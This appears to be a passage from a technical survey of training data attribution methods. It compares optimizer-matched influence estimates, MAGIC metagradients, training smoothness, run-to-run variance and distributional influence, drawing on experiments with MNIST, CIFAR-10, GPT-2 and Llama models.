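| CNN | $10^{-6}$ | 0.767 | 0.523 | 0.480 | 0.616 |

The formula that matched the optimizer did better in every row. AdamW-influence lost its advantage when the networks were trained with SGD, which is strong evidence that the gain comes from matching the optimizer.

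But matching the optimizer did not make the estimates accurate at ordinary learning rates. At $10^{-3}$, a common default for AdamW, the correlation was 0.205 for the MLP and 0.090 for the CNN. The largest relative improvement in the table, 500%, is an increase from 0.015 to 0.090. The high correlations come from runs that barely changed the network, since 78 steps of AdamW at $10^{-5}$ typically move a parameter by less than 0.001.

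The language models also had short training runs. A pretrained GPT-2 continued training for three passes over Wikipedia text, and Llama 3.2-1B trained for one pass over 512 examples of instructions and answers. Each correlation is based on 50 training examples.

| Model and training data | Steps | Learning rate | AdamW-influence | SGD-influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 512 blocks of 128 tokens | 48 | $10^{-4}$ | 0.734 | 0.372 |
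| | | $5\times10^{-5}$ | 0.825 | 0.432 |
| | | $10^{-5}$ | 0.842 | 0.480 |
| GPT-2, 512 blocks of 256 tokens | 48 | $10^{-4}$ | 0.672 | 0.321 |
| | | $5\times10^{-5}$ | 0.787 | 0.383 |
| | | $10^{-5}$ | 0.810 | 0.420 |
| GPT-2, 1,024 blocks of 256 tokens | 96 | $10^{-4}$ | 0.327 | 0.158 |
| | | $5\times10^{-5}$ | 0.471 | 0.223 |
| | | $10^{-5}$ | 0.785 | 0.393 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, 512 examples | 64 | $6\times10^{-6}$ | 0.276 | 0.156 |
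| | | $2\times10^{-6}$ | 0.342 | 0.197 |
| | | $5\times10^{-7}$ | 0.665 | 0.330 |

AdamW-influence roughly doubled the correlation in most of these settings. The Llama results are less encouraging than they look. The learning rate was set to rise over the first 100 steps, but the run ended after 64, so the model trained at even lower rates than those in the table.

### Why error grows with the learning rate and the remaining steps

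With the right optimizer, most of the remaining error in the MNIST MLP came from estimating the change in the final parameters. Converting this change into a change in test loss added little error. Deng and colleagues counted the conversion error together with system errors, and the total was consistently small, so rounding and irreproducible operations can't explain much of the disagreement.

The Taylor expansion treats the curvature as constant between the actual and counterfactual runs. If their parameters differ by $\delta_t$, the error in the estimated gradient difference is roughly proportional to $\lVert\delta_t\rVert^2$. The optimizer multiplies this error by the learning rate and adds it to the parameters. A higher learning rate also makes the initial difference larger, so doubling the learning rate can more than double the error at each step.

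Every later step adds another error and passes on the earlier ones, so fewer errors build up for examples used near the end of training than for those used at the start. For both MNIST networks, the error in the estimated parameters was smaller for later examples and at lower learning rates. Near the end of training, AdamW-influence ranked the examples within a minibatch almost perfectly at all three learning rates that Deng and colleagues compared. Consistent with this pattern, doubling the number of blocks, and therefore of steps, lowered the correlation for GPT-2 from 0.672 to 0.327 at a learning rate of $10^{-4}$.

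When the learning rate is low or few training steps remain, the Taylor error is small, so the error from assuming the wrong optimizer makes up a larger share of the total. Correcting the optimizer therefore helps most when the rest of the estimate is already fairly accurate.

A lower learning rate did not always improve the correlations. For the CNN trained with SGD, the correlation fell from 0.808 at $10^{-3}$ to 0.616 at $10^{-6}$, even though the Taylor error should nearly vanish at the lower rate. The estimates for this network used only a random subset of its parameters, which could explain the remaining disagreement. Rounding could also matter when the actual effects are so small.

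### Predicting the error without retraining

Since the Taylor error depends on quantities that AdamW-influence already tracks, Deng and colleagues used them to predict which estimates are least accurate. For parameter $i$, their error proxy approximates the new error at step $t$ as

$$|r_{t,i}|\sim\eta_t\left(\frac{\lVert\delta_t\rVert^2}{\sqrt{\hat v_{t,i}}}+\frac{[H_t\delta_t]_i^2}{\hat v_{t,i}}\right),$$

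where $\delta_t$ is now the estimated difference between the runs. The first term reflects the change in curvature between them and has a counterpart under SGD. The second arises because AdamW divides by a running average of squared gradients, which itself changes when an example is missing. The proxy adds up these errors over the remaining steps and ignores how later training shrinks or amplifies them. This is reasonable if each step changes existing differences only slightly. It requires one extra Hessian-vector product per step and no counterfactual runs.

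The proxy was tested by running the counterfactual for all 4,992 training images, on both MNIST networks and at two learning rates. Its Spearman correlation with the actual parameter error ranged from 0.83 to 0.89.

This result is useful, but it doesn't give a margin of error for an influence score. The formula omits constant factors, so the proxy ranks errors without giving their size. These errors are in the whole parameter vector and may have little effect on a particular test example. Part of the correlation probably reflects the number of remaining steps, because the comparison pooled images from the whole run. Examples with large effects also tend to have large errors, so a high proxy value doesn't necessarily mean that an estimate is poor relative to the effect.

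### Looking fewer steps ahead

Estimating an example's effect a few steps after the model trains on it, instead of at the end of training, can limit the error. Deng and colleagues used this to select data during training. At each step, they drew a set of candidate examples, estimated how much training on each would lower the validation loss $K$ steps later, and trained on those with the largest estimated reductions.

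A small $K$ leaves out later consequences, while a large $K$ lets more error build up. On MNIST, the best of the four tested values of $K$ was 5 at a learning rate of $10^{-2}$, 10 at $10^{-3}$ and 25 at $10^{-4}$, which is consistent with the error analysis.

They also fine-tuned Llama 3.2-1B on half of the candidates from an instruction dataset and measured its perplexity (prediction error, where lower is better) on separate questions. Selecting data during training with AdamW-influence and $K=2$ gave a perplexity of 1.89, compared with 2.03 for SGD-influence used the same way. Scoring the data over a complete earlier run and then retraining gave 1.96 with AdamW-influence and 2.15 with TracIn. The short horizon therefore worked at least as well for choosing data, although it can't measure how an early example affected the finished model.

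## Exact derivatives through training and when they predict retraining

An approximate estimator can disagree with retraining because it estimates curvature crudely, compresses gradients, assumes the wrong optimizer, or treats the effect of removing an example as proportional to the weight removed. Computing the derivative exactly rules out the first three causes. Retraining with the original initialization and data order also rules out random variation. The remaining causes are numerical instability and nonlinearity in the effect of removing the example.

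Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, set up this kind of test. They write a measurement of the final model, such as its loss on a test example, as a function $f(w)$ of the weights on the $N$ training examples. Ordinary training sets every weight to 1, and removing example $k$ sets $w_k$ to 0. The estimated effect of removing a set $S$ is

$$f(\mathbf 1-\mathbf 1_S)-f(\mathbf 1)\approx-\sum_{k\in S}\frac{\partial f}{\partial w_k}(\mathbf 1),$$

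where $\mathbf 1$ is the vector of ones and $\mathbf 1_S$ has ones only for the removed examples. For a strongly convex loss at its minimum, these derivatives match the inverse-Hessian formula. MAGIC computes them by differentiating through the training steps that actually took place.

The derivative is exact, but the prediction is still a straight-line estimate, and its error in the example of averaging ten measurements is still 10%.

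For plain SGD, MAGIC's derivative equals SGD-influence with exact minibatch Hessians. Hara and colleagues had already computed this derivative for small networks, where its Kendall's $\tau$ with the actual effects was as low as 0.45. The exact derivative alone therefore can't explain the much better results that Ilyas and Engstrom report. They also changed the training procedure so that the model responds smoothly to small changes in the weights.

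### Replaying training backwards

Let $s_t$ be the state of training at step $t$, which includes the parameters and any running averages that the optimizer keeps. Each training step computes $s_{t+1}=h_t(s_t,w)$. The method tracks the running metagradient $\Delta_t$, which is the derivative of the measurement with respect to $s_t$. (A metagradient is a gradient taken through the training process.) It starts with $\Delta_T$, the gradient at the final state, and repeats three operations for each step from last to first:

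1. Load the state $s_t$ and the minibatch for that step.
2. Compute $(\partial h_t/\partial w)^{\top}\Delta_{t+1}$, the effect of the example weights through this step, and add it to the scores.
3. Compute $\Delta_t=(\partial h_t/\partial s_t)^{\top}\Delta_{t+1}$.

For SGD, the third operation multiplies the metagradient by $I-\eta_tH_t$, the same factor as in the product formula.

The backward pass needs every state in reverse order. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) uses an algorithm called REPLAY to avoid storing them all. REPLAY divides the run into $k$ segments and saves only the first state of each. To recover the states inside a segment, it reruns that part of training and subdivides it in the same way. This stores about $k\log_kT$ states and adds about $\log_kT$ runs' worth of training steps. With $k=10$ and $T=50{,}000$ steps,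 that is about 47 states and five extra runs. For the 410-million-parameter model mentioned earlier, storage for the parameters would fall from 80 terabytes to under 100 gigabytes. The repeated steps must reproduce the original states, so the data order and every other random choice must be fixed.

In practice, a backward pass takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. For a single CIFAR-10 test image, the pass was much faster than TRAK or EK-FAC, but each additional test image needs its own pass.

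A single backward pass can also differentiate a weighted sum of several test losses. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) used this to estimate the scores for 500 test images from 50 backward passes. Their best method reached an LDS of 0.34, compared with 0.91 for 500 separate passes, so reducing the computation this much brought back a large approximation error.

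### Making training smooth

Engstrom and colleagues found that standard training often gave infinite metagradients, or finite ones that were little use for optimization. They traced this to a lack of smoothness. A function $f$ is $\beta$-smooth at $w$ if

$$\lVert\nabla f(w)-\nabla f(w')\rVert\le\beta\lVert w-w'\rVert$$

for every $w'$. A small $\beta$ means that the gradient at $w$ remains a good guide some distance away.

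It is impossible to check every $w'$, so they define a measure called metasmoothness that needs only three training runs. If $v$ is a direction in which to change the training set-up and $h$ is a small step size, it is

$$\left|\frac{f(w+2hv)-2f(w+hv)+f(w)}{h^2}\right|.$$

This estimates how fast the slope changes in the direction $v$, so smaller values are better. For practical use, a score between $-1$ and 1 replaces it. The score measures whether each model parameter moves in the same direction under two successive small changes to the set-up, giving more weight to parameters that move further. Higher values mean smoother training.

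They tested this by changing the pixels of 1,000 training images for a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10. The standard training procedures were not smooth. Widening the network, moving batch normalization (a layer that rescales a network's internal values) before the nonlinearities and scaling down the final outputs all made training smoother. The smoothest versions were nearly as accurate as the most accurate ones, and metagradients changed their validation loss more effectively. This is indirect evidence about data removal, since the test changed pixels and measured smoothness in only one direction.

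Adam and AdamW need another change because they divide by $\sqrt v$, where $v$ is the running average of squared gradients. The derivative of $\sqrt v$ is $1/(2\sqrt v)$, which is 500,000 when $v=10^{-12}$. Replacing $\sqrt v$ with $\sqrt{v+\varepsilon_{\text{root}}}$, where $\varepsilon_{\text{root}}=10^{-6}$, lowers the derivative to 500.

Ilyas and Engstrom also found that a few hundred steps of preliminary training could make the rest of the run smooth enough, but the scores then leave out the effect of the data used in those steps. MAGIC works best when the developer plans for it before training, and it may fail on a model already trained in the usual way.

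They argue that without smoothness, no method that adds up the effects of examples can predict retraining well. This claim is probably too strong. Suppose that removing a fraction $u$ of an example's weight changes the loss by $u+0.01\sin(1000u)$. The slope at $u=0$ is 11, but removing the whole example changes the loss by 1.01. A straight line fitted to the results of several retraining runs would predict that change well, whereas the exact derivative gives a prediction about 11 times too large.

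### How well MAGIC predicts random removals

Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC on a ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-10, GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, and Gemma-2B fine-tuned on instructions. They removed random subsets of the data, retrained with the same seed and data order, and computed the LDS. With 1% of the data removed, MAGIC scored 0.96 on the ResNet-9, compared with 0.25 for the best earlier method. On Gemma-2B it scored 0.97, while TRAK and EK-FAC did no better than chance. MAGIC's predictions were also about the right magnitude.

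The comparison favours MAGIC, because TRAK and EK-FAC don't use the order of the data and are better suited to predicting an average over seeds. The scores also aren't comparable with the usual LDS, for which researchers remove at least half the data. MAGIC's accuracy declined as Ilyas and Engstrom increased the share removed to 20%.

Chen and colleagues give exact figures for two other training runs, using 300 retrained models for each removal share.

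| Model | Training steps | LDS, 1% removed | LDS, 5% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, trained on CIFAR-10 | 2,000 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| 92-million-parameter language model, fine-tuned on short stories | 256 | 0.995 | 0.996 |

The language model's response was almost perfectly linear over this range, perhaps because fine-tuning was short and used a very low peak learning rate of $5\times10^{-6}$.

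Chen and colleagues prove that if the effects of individual examples add up, the Pearson correlation over random subsets equals the Pearson correlation between the estimated and true scores of single examples. An LDS this close to 1 therefore leaves little room for errors in the larger individual scores, although the smallest ones could still be wrong.

### Models learning arithmetic

Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, tested MAGIC on language models with 86 million or 152 million parameters, trained from scratch. The main training mixture was half web text and half synthetic arithmetic, which included problems that require multiplying and then adding, but none that require adding and then multiplying. The test was whether the models could solve 200 problems of this missing kind, such as adding 45 to 7 and multiplying the result by 3.

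The smaller model trained for 30,518 steps, and the metagradient grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per backward step. At this rate, a number that starts near 1 exceeds the largest value single precision can store within about 18,000 to 22,000 steps. In the actual calculation, 44.7% of the scores for blocks of training text were infinite or undefined.

Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues then clipped the metagradient, shrinking it whenever it became too large. All the scores were now finite, but the LDS was only 0.22 for one seed and 0.17 for another. Each LDS is based on 12 retrained models, and the correlation between two unrelated rankings of 12 items has a standard deviation of 0.30. The scores could therefore be anywhere from useless to moderately informative, but they were clearly much worse than in the earlier MAGIC experiments.

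This is a test of clipped scores, which are no longer exact derivatives. Each time clipping shrinks the metagradient, the scores for all earlier training steps shrink relative to those for later ones. Dividing the metagradient by a known factor and recording that factor separately would preserve the derivative. But at the measured growth rate, the metagradient would grow more than $10^{50}$-fold over the run, and the resulting predictions would be far too large to be useful.

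None of the smoothing settings that Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues tried gave both a capable model and stable scores for a full run. In a short test, $\varepsilon_{\text{root}}=0$ gave infinite or undefined scores and $10^{-6}$ gave an LDS of 0.96. When they raised $\varepsilon_{\text{root}}$ to $10^{-4}$ or $10^{-2}$ for a full run, the model no longer learned arithmetic.

### Short windows of training

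They had more success with short windows. In each window, they trained from a saved checkpoint for a limited number of steps on a chosen set of blocks and attributed the result only to those blocks. For the larger model, they ran four windows of 100 steps on text the model had not yet seen. They retrained 48 times per window, each time removing a random 1% of the blocks, and measured the effect on eight test problems.

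| Problems solved at the start of the window | Median LDS | Range over test problems |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 200 | 0.991 | 0.980–0.995 |
| 17 of 200 | 0.863 | 0.777–0.960 |
| 89 of 200 | 0.992 | 0.983–0.996 |
| 174 of 200 | 0.991 | 0.985–0.994 |

Gradient similarity computed at the starting checkpoint did far worse, scoring 0.21 and 0.13 on two windows from other 152-million-parameter models. Following the training steps therefore matters even over a short period.

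On the smaller model, accuracy varied much more.

| Steps in the window | Blocks per step | LDS |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 512 | 0.90 to 0.99 |
| 100 | 128 | 0.85 |
| 100 | 256 | 0.57 to 0.94 |
| 200 | 256 | 0.28 |
| 400 | 256 | $-0.08$ |

A window with only 64 blocks per step scored 0.08. Batch size and the number of steps changed together across much of this experiment, because smaller batches need more steps to get through the same data, so Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues don't name either as the main cause. The windows with 256 blocks per step are more informative because their batch size stayed the same, but the longer ones also processed more data. The experiment lacks a comparison with a 100-step window using 512 blocks per step on the smaller model.

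The 400-step window comes closest to isolating nonlinearity in this study, because it used the unclipped derivative and the retraining runs kept the same starting state and data order. Overflow can't explain the result, since growth of 0.4% to 0.5% per step would multiply the metagradient by a factor of only five to seven over 400 steps. The most likely explanation is that removing 1% of the blocks changed the rest of training too much for a linear estimate to be accurate, although accumulated rounding errors could also have contributed.

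The derivative can still predict retraining well beyond a few hundred steps. Chen and colleagues trained a ResNet-9 for 2,000 steps, and its LDS was still 0.91. How far the derivative can be trusted depends on the training procedure and the stage of training. It probably also depends on the learning rate, as Deng and colleagues found for their first-order estimates.

### How small differences grow

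*The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) measured how sensitive training is to small changes. The researchers copied a partly trained network, changed the copy slightly, and then trained both with the same data order and other random choices. They then measured the loss barrier, which is how far the loss rises on a straight path between the two final networks. A high barrier means the two networks ended in different valleys of the loss.

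For a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, changing a single weight at initialization caused a large barrier. The same change had much less effect after 0.5% of training. Halfway through, only changes as large as 10% of the network's initial scale produced a barrier. Some of the changes were in the direction of a minibatch gradient, much like those caused by skipping or adding training examples.

Kwok and colleagues found that wider and shallower networks, larger batches and a slower initial rise in the learning rate made training more stable, while Adam and weight decay made it less stable. They found no setting that removed the instability at initialization. Network width and batch size also affected smoothness in Engstrom and colleagues' experiments, so the two studies may have measured related properties.

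Pretrained networks were far more stable, which may help explain why MAGIC does so well on fine-tuning. But on two language tasks, the BERT checkpoint with the most pretraining was the least stable of the three tested.

This sensitivity is linked to exploding metagradients. Let $J_t=\partial s_{t+1}/\partial s_t$ be the matrix that carries a tiny difference in the state through one training step. The product $J_{T-1}\cdots J_a$ then carries a difference at step $a$ to the end of training. The backward pass multiplies by the transpose of this product, which can stretch vectors by the same maximum factor. So if tiny differences grow exponentially during training, metagradients can also grow exponentially in the backward pass.

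*Gradient Flossing* (2023) describes this relationship for recurrent neural networks, which apply the same function repeatedly to a sequence. Gradients explode when the Lyapunov exponent, the average logarithm of growth per step, is positive. *Gradients are Not All You Need* (Metz, Freeman and Schoenholz, 2021) found the same problem in physics simulations and in attempts to train an optimizer by differentiating through its steps.

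However, Kwok and colleagues found that the actual distance between their networks did not grow exponentially. It was also nearly the same for small and large initial changes, whereas a linear response would make it proportional to the initial change. This is probably because exponential growth applies only while the difference is tiny. Once two networks are far enough apart, they follow different gradients, and the derivative at the original run no longer describes the distance between them. This could explain how a metagradient can overflow even though removing a block of text has only a modest effect.

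### What an exact derivative guarantees

Complete removal changes an example's weight from 1 to 0, so any guarantee requires a limit on how much the slope changes along the way. If $f$ is $\beta$-smooth at the original weights, the error in estimating the effect of removing $s$ examples is at most

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\lVert\mathbf 1_S\rVert^2=\frac{\beta s}{2}.$$

For a single example, this error bound is informative only if the estimated effect is larger than $\beta/2$. For random groups, positive and negative scores partly cancel, so the differences between predictions grow roughly with $\sqrt s$, while the error bound grows with $s$. This fits the decline in MAGIC's accuracy as more data is removed. In practice, $\beta$ is unknown, and the three-run smoothness test can't measure it because the test only compares nearby points in one direction.

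The tests with random groups also don't cover every removal a user might care about. Deleting all the examples with the highest scores removes ones whose estimated effects add up instead of cancelling, which can change the model far more than removing a random group of the same size. A high LDS for random removals is therefore only indirect evidence that the estimate will be accurate for a targeted one.

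### Rankings that do not transfer between runs

Even a well-validated score may apply only to the run that produced it. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues compared four windows that used the same blocks but differed in batch size, optimizer or $\varepsilon_{\text{root}}$. The windows' block rankings had Spearman correlations between $-0.01$ and 0.09. Rankings from runs of the smaller model with different seeds agreed no better, and their most influential blocks overlapped about as often as expected by chance. Scores in many individual windows predicted retraining well, so estimation error is unlikely to explain all of this disagreement, and the same block can have different effects in different runs.

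Patterns by type of data were more consistent. The arithmetic came in four formats: worked examples, single calculations, verbal descriptions and computer code. In the larger model, when it was starting to solve the test problems, worked examples and single calculations were more than twice as common among the most helpful 5% of blocks as in the data overall. They were equally common among the most harmful 5%. Web text was rare in both groups. This pattern held across seeds and settings but weakened once the model had mastered the task.

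These formats were common at both extremes, which shows that the model was sensitive to them but not that they helped overall. To measure their overall benefit, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues removed one format at a time and trained on the remaining data for eight passes, with three seeds per format.

| Data removed | Test problems solved, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Random blocks | 148 |
| Worked examples | 0 |
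| Single calculations | 126 |
| Computer code | 139 |
| Verbal descriptions | 144 |

The formats ranked in the same order here as they did by share of the most helpful blocks. With only four formats, this would happen by chance one time in 24. Worked examples were also the only training data in the same format as the test problems, so removing them may have left the model unable to answer in that format, however well it could do arithmetic. This explanation doesn't apply to the single calculations, which had a different format and never combined two operations.

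## Random variation between training runs

Two runs on the same data usually start from different random parameters and divide the examples into different minibatches, so they produce different models. If $\xi$ stands for all these random choices, any measurement of the trained model, such as its loss on a test example, is a random variable $m(\mathcal D,\xi)$. This variation may explain why the rankings of text blocks in the arithmetic experiments did not carry over from one run to another.

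The influence of $z_k$ in a single run is $m(\mathcal D\setminus z_k,\xi)-m(\mathcal D,\xi)$, with the random choices $\xi$ held fixed. Averaging this over $\xi$ gives its mean influence. Removing an example can also change how much models differ between runs without changing their average.

*F-INE* (Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues, 2025) shows why the mean influence may not be enough. Suppose that removing one example always raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, while removing another raises it by 1 point in one run out of ten and otherwise does nothing. Both examples have the same mean influence. Someone who plans to retrain once and wants a reliable gain should remove the first example, but someone who will train many models and keep the best should remove the second.

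### How many runs it takes to detect one example

Suppose that test loss varies between runs with a standard deviation of $\sigma=0.01$, and that removing an example raises its mean by $\delta=0.0001$. To detect this shift, we could train $n$ models with the example and $n$ without it, then compare the averages. For a two-sided test at the 5% significance level with an 80% chance of success, the number of runs needed in each group is about

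$$n=\frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2\sigma^2}{\delta^2}\approx 15.7\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\delta^2}.$$

This comes to about 157,000 runs per group. If the effects of 100 such examples add up, removing them all shifts the mean by 0.01, which requires only about 16 runs per group. If the effects have random signs, they partly cancel, and the typical shift is 0.001, which requires about 1,570 runs per group.

Using the same seeds in both groups reduces the number of runs needed if the paired runs stay similar. If their losses have a correlation of 0.9, the number falls by a factor of ten, to about 15,700 pairs. But small changes early in training can send two runs to different minima even when they share a seed, and then pairing helps much less.

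The invented numbers are not extreme. Vary and colleagues measured noise ratios $\lambda$ for random halves of a dataset, which allow a rough calculation for real models. Here $\lambda$ is the variance between runs divided by the variance between subsets. If the effects of $N$ examples are additive, choosing a random half contributes a variance of about $N/4$ times the variance of the single-example effects. A typical single effect is therefore about $\sqrt{4/(N\lambda)}$ times the standard deviation between runs.

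| Model and data | $N$ | $\lambda$ | Typical single effect, relative to variation between runs | Runs per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 3.43 | 0.5% | 670,000 |
| BERT, question answering | 50,000 | 0.19 | 2.1% | 37,000 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 4,656 | 0.39 | 4.7% | 7,100 |

These figures are only order-of-magnitude estimates, because the values of $\lambda$ are medians over test examples and the effects may not add up exactly. The GPT-2 runs also shared seeds across subsets, and Vary and colleagues subtracted the noise common to all subsets. The most influential examples for a given prediction would need far fewer runs, but measuring the effect of a typical CIFAR-10 image would take over a million. Vary and colleagues trained 12,000 networks to study the effects of random halves.

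### Measured effects of single examples

*A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (Nguyen, Seo and Oh, 2023) treats each trained model as a sample from a Bayesian posterior, a probability distribution over parameters given the data. An example's influence therefore also has a distribution. The experiments use very small datasets, where single examples should matter more.

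The researchers used two datasets. One had 150 training images and 900 test images of handwritten digits from three classes, and the other had 500 training and 500 test images from CIFAR-10. For each training image, they compared models trained with and without it. They varied either the initialization or the composition of the minibatches, using ten runs and the last five checkpoints of each. They then tested whether the average effect on each test image differed from zero. The table gives the average p-values for a two-layer convolutional network. Low values mean that the effect was consistent relative to the noise.

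| Data | What varied | Leave-one-out retraining | Influence function | Gradient similarity | Gradient cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Initialization | 0.331 | 0.352 | 0.363 | 0.003 |
| Digits | Minibatches | 0.025 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | Initialization | 0.692 | 0.575 | 0.587 | 0.356 |
| CIFAR-10 | Minibatches | 0.487 | 0.484 | 0.517 | 0.236 |

Initialization caused more noise than the minibatches did. With a fixed initialization, nearly every digit image had a consistent effect on every test image, but a different initialization could give different effects that are just as consistent.

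The p-values are better for comparing settings than for judging how many effects are real. If no image had any effect, an exact test would give p-values that average about 0.5, so the value of 0.692 suggests the test is miscalibrated. The published formula makes the p-values too small by treating the 2,500 differences between 50 models trained with an image and 50 trained without it as independent. But both groups start from the same initializations, and the test counts this shared variation as noise, which makes the p-values too large.

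Larger models were noisier. When only the minibatches varied, the average p-value for retraining on digits rose from 0.025 to 0.370 with a third convolutional layer, and to 0.786 for a vision transformer. The transformer had about as many trainable parameters as the three-layer network, so their number can't explain the second increase. With more training data, the variation in influence first grew and then shrank, because the effects became very small.

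Nguyen and colleagues also averaged each method's scores over the runs and compared them with the average effects of retraining. In the digit experiment with varied initializations, none of the methods' averages correlated with those from retraining. Scores that are stable across runs can still be poor estimates of the effect. The gradient cosine, which ignores the lengths of the two gradients, was far more stable than retraining, which they describe as overconfidence.

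They recommend trusting attribution only for pairs of training and test examples with consistent effects across training runs. Such pairs were rare but appeared in most of their experiments. Finding them requires repeated retraining, which attribution methods are supposed to avoid. Evaluating only these pairs also shows little about how accurate the scores are for other pairs.

### Scores that change with the shuffle

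Panda and colleagues trained a small network on part of MNIST twice, swapping only the positions of the first two images of the digit 1 between runs. One of the two images received a high influence score when it came first and a much lower score when it came second. For influence functions, TRAK and TracIn, the sets of images each method selected also overlapped little between runs with different shuffles.

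This instability makes the scores unreliable for deciding which data to delete before a new run, but they may still be accurate for the run they were computed on. An example's actual effect can also depend on its position, as the two copies in the 50-step run showed. Distinguishing an inaccurate score from a change in the actual effect requires comparing each score with a counterfactual for the same run.

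Their alternative definition asks how easily someone could tell from the result of training whether an example was in the data. A test for this has a false-positive rate $\alpha$ and a false-negative rate $\beta$. If the results with and without the example follow two normal distributions with the same spread, then

$$\mu=\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)-\Phi^{-1}(\beta)$$

is the same for every threshold, where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into the corresponding point of the standard normal distribution. The size of $\mu$ is the shift in the mean divided by the standard deviation. In the invented example it is 0.01, so a test on one run with a false-positive rate of 5% would detect the removal 5.1% of the time. For the 100 examples together, $\mu$ is 1 and the detection rate is 26%.

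Panda and colleagues argue that a single number is enough because training consists of many similar steps, whose combined effect approaches the normal case. But their composition theorem gives only an upper limit on how easy the two cases are to tell apart, and the final loss need not be normally distributed. For instance, if runs end in one of two minima, the loss distribution can have two peaks. The description also doesn't fit an example whose removal changes only the spread of the loss.

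The f-INE algorithm avoids retraining by using checkpoints from one training run and an auxiliary model. At each checkpoint, it compares the test gradient with the gradients of a random batch, once with the training example added and once without it. It then measures how well the two sets of values can be separated. This captures variation over the course of a run, which may differ from the variation between runs. The main model trains on the example throughout, so the algorithm never measures the effect of leaving it out of training.

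One test of f-INE used a Llama-3.1-8B language model fine-tuned on an instruction dataset with 50 added examples biased against either Joe Biden or abortion. For Biden, the top 20% of f-INE's ranking contained over 60% of the biased examples, compared with 44% for LESS, a version of TracIn adapted to language models. Across three seeds, the standard deviation of f-INE's scores relative to their mean was on average 64% lower than that of LESS. On MNIST with 20% of the labels wrong, f-INE found mislabelled images about as well as TracIn.

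The retrieval result is evidence that the distribution of gradient similarities contains information that the average misses. In one case, a subtly biased text had nearly the same average similarity with and without the example, but a few checkpoints gave unusually high values. The lower variability is harder to interpret because the algorithm tries many thresholds and keeps the largest value of $\mu$. This moves scores away from zero, which lowers the standard deviation relative to the mean even if the scores contain no more information.

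### What averaging over models repairs

The usual response to unstable scores is ensembling, which means computing the scores on several independently trained models and averaging them. Let $c$ be the noise-to-signal ratio of a method's predictions, defined like $\lambda$ for the retrained models. With $E$ models in the ensemble and $R$ retraining runs per subset, the analysis by Vary and colleagues implies an expected correlation of about

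$$\frac{\rho}{\sqrt{(1+c/E)(1+\lambda/R)}},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the average prediction and the average result of retraining. For example, if $\rho=0.6$, $c=3$ and there is no noise in the retrained results, one model scores 0.30, ten score 0.53 and a hundred score 0.59. No ensemble can be expected to exceed 0.6.

On all three tasks, Vary and colleagues could usually use this formula to predict the linear datamodeling score (LDS) of larger ensembles from two models, with an error below 0.01. The exception was TRAK on CIFAR-10 with one model per set of scores, which was so noisy that they needed five models instead of two.

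Averaging reduces errors that differ randomly between models, including some of the noise from random projections, but not errors that recur in every model, such as those from too much damping, a poor curvature approximation or the wrong optimizer. On GPT-2, an ensemble of ten EK-FAC influence functions had an LDS of 0.464 with five retraining runs per subset. Correcting for the remaining noise in the retrained models raises this only to about 0.48. Some noise may remain in the ensemble's scores, but errors shared by all ten models probably account for much of the gap between 0.48 and a perfect score of 1.

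Ensembling also changes the target from the effect in one run to the average effect across runs. If an example helps in half the runs and hurts about as much in the other half, the ensemble score will be near zero, which is correct as a mean but wrong for every individual model.

### Influence on the distribution of models

Mlodozeniec and colleagues make the distribution itself the target of attribution. Let $X$ be a measurement on a model trained with $z_k$ and $Y$ the same measurement on a model trained without it. The distributional influence of $z_k$ is some measure of the difference between the distributions of $X$ and $Y$. Mlodozeniec and colleagues consider three such measures, given here with a positive sign for an increase after removal:

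- mean influence, $\mathbb E(Y)-\mathbb E(X)$
- variance influence, $\mathrm{Var}(Y)-\mathrm{Var}(X)$
- Wasserstein influence, $\mathcal W_2(X,Y)$

When each outcome is a single number, such as a loss, the Wasserstein distance $\mathcal W_2$ between two equal-sized sets of outcomes is the root mean square of the gaps after sorting each set and pairing the values in order. For two normal distributions with means $\mu_1, \mu_2$ and standard deviations $\sigma_1, \sigma_2$, it is $\sqrt{(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2+(\sigma_1-\sigma_2)^2}$.

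Suppose the test loss of models trained on all the data has a mean of 0.500 and a standard deviation of 0.010 across training runs. The table shows the influence of two examples.

| Example removed | New mean | New standard deviation | Mean influence | Variance influence | Wasserstein influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.503 | 0.010 | 0.003 | 0 | 0.003 |
| B | 0.500 | 0.020 | 0 | 0.0003 | 0.010 |

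The ordinary score would rank A as more influential than B, although removing B makes training much less predictable. Mlodozeniec and colleagues similarly found that, in a simple regression, the example with the largest effect on the mean prediction differed from the one with the largest Wasserstein influence. They also found MNIST images whose removal changed the variance much more than the mean, and confirmed this by retraining.

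To estimate these quantities without retraining, they train several models on the full data and shift each one by its estimated response to the removal. The original and shifted models serve as samples from the two distributions. On the Concrete dataset, this method predicted the distribution after removing a group of examples better than assuming no change, in both means and Wasserstein distance.

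The standard LDS only tests predictions of mean influence. Mlodozeniec and colleagues propose versions for other measures of influence and point out that these need almost no extra computation, since researchers already train several models per subset. However, with five runs per subset, the estimated standard deviation of normally distributed losses is typically off by about 35%. The Wasserstein distance between two small samples is also positive even when both come from the same distribution. The new scores would probably need more runs per subset to be as reliable as the standard LDS.

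One practical test retrained a vision transformer without 5,000 CIFAR-10 images that influence functions predicted to be harmful. One version used scores from a single model and retrained with that model's seed, while the other averaged scores over ten models. Both improved accuracy over training on all the data, and the ten-model scores gave larger gains on average. This suggests a score from one model doesn't predict the result of retraining with the same seed especially well. But averaging also reduces noise in the scores, so the result doesn't establish that influence functions estimate a distributional quantity.

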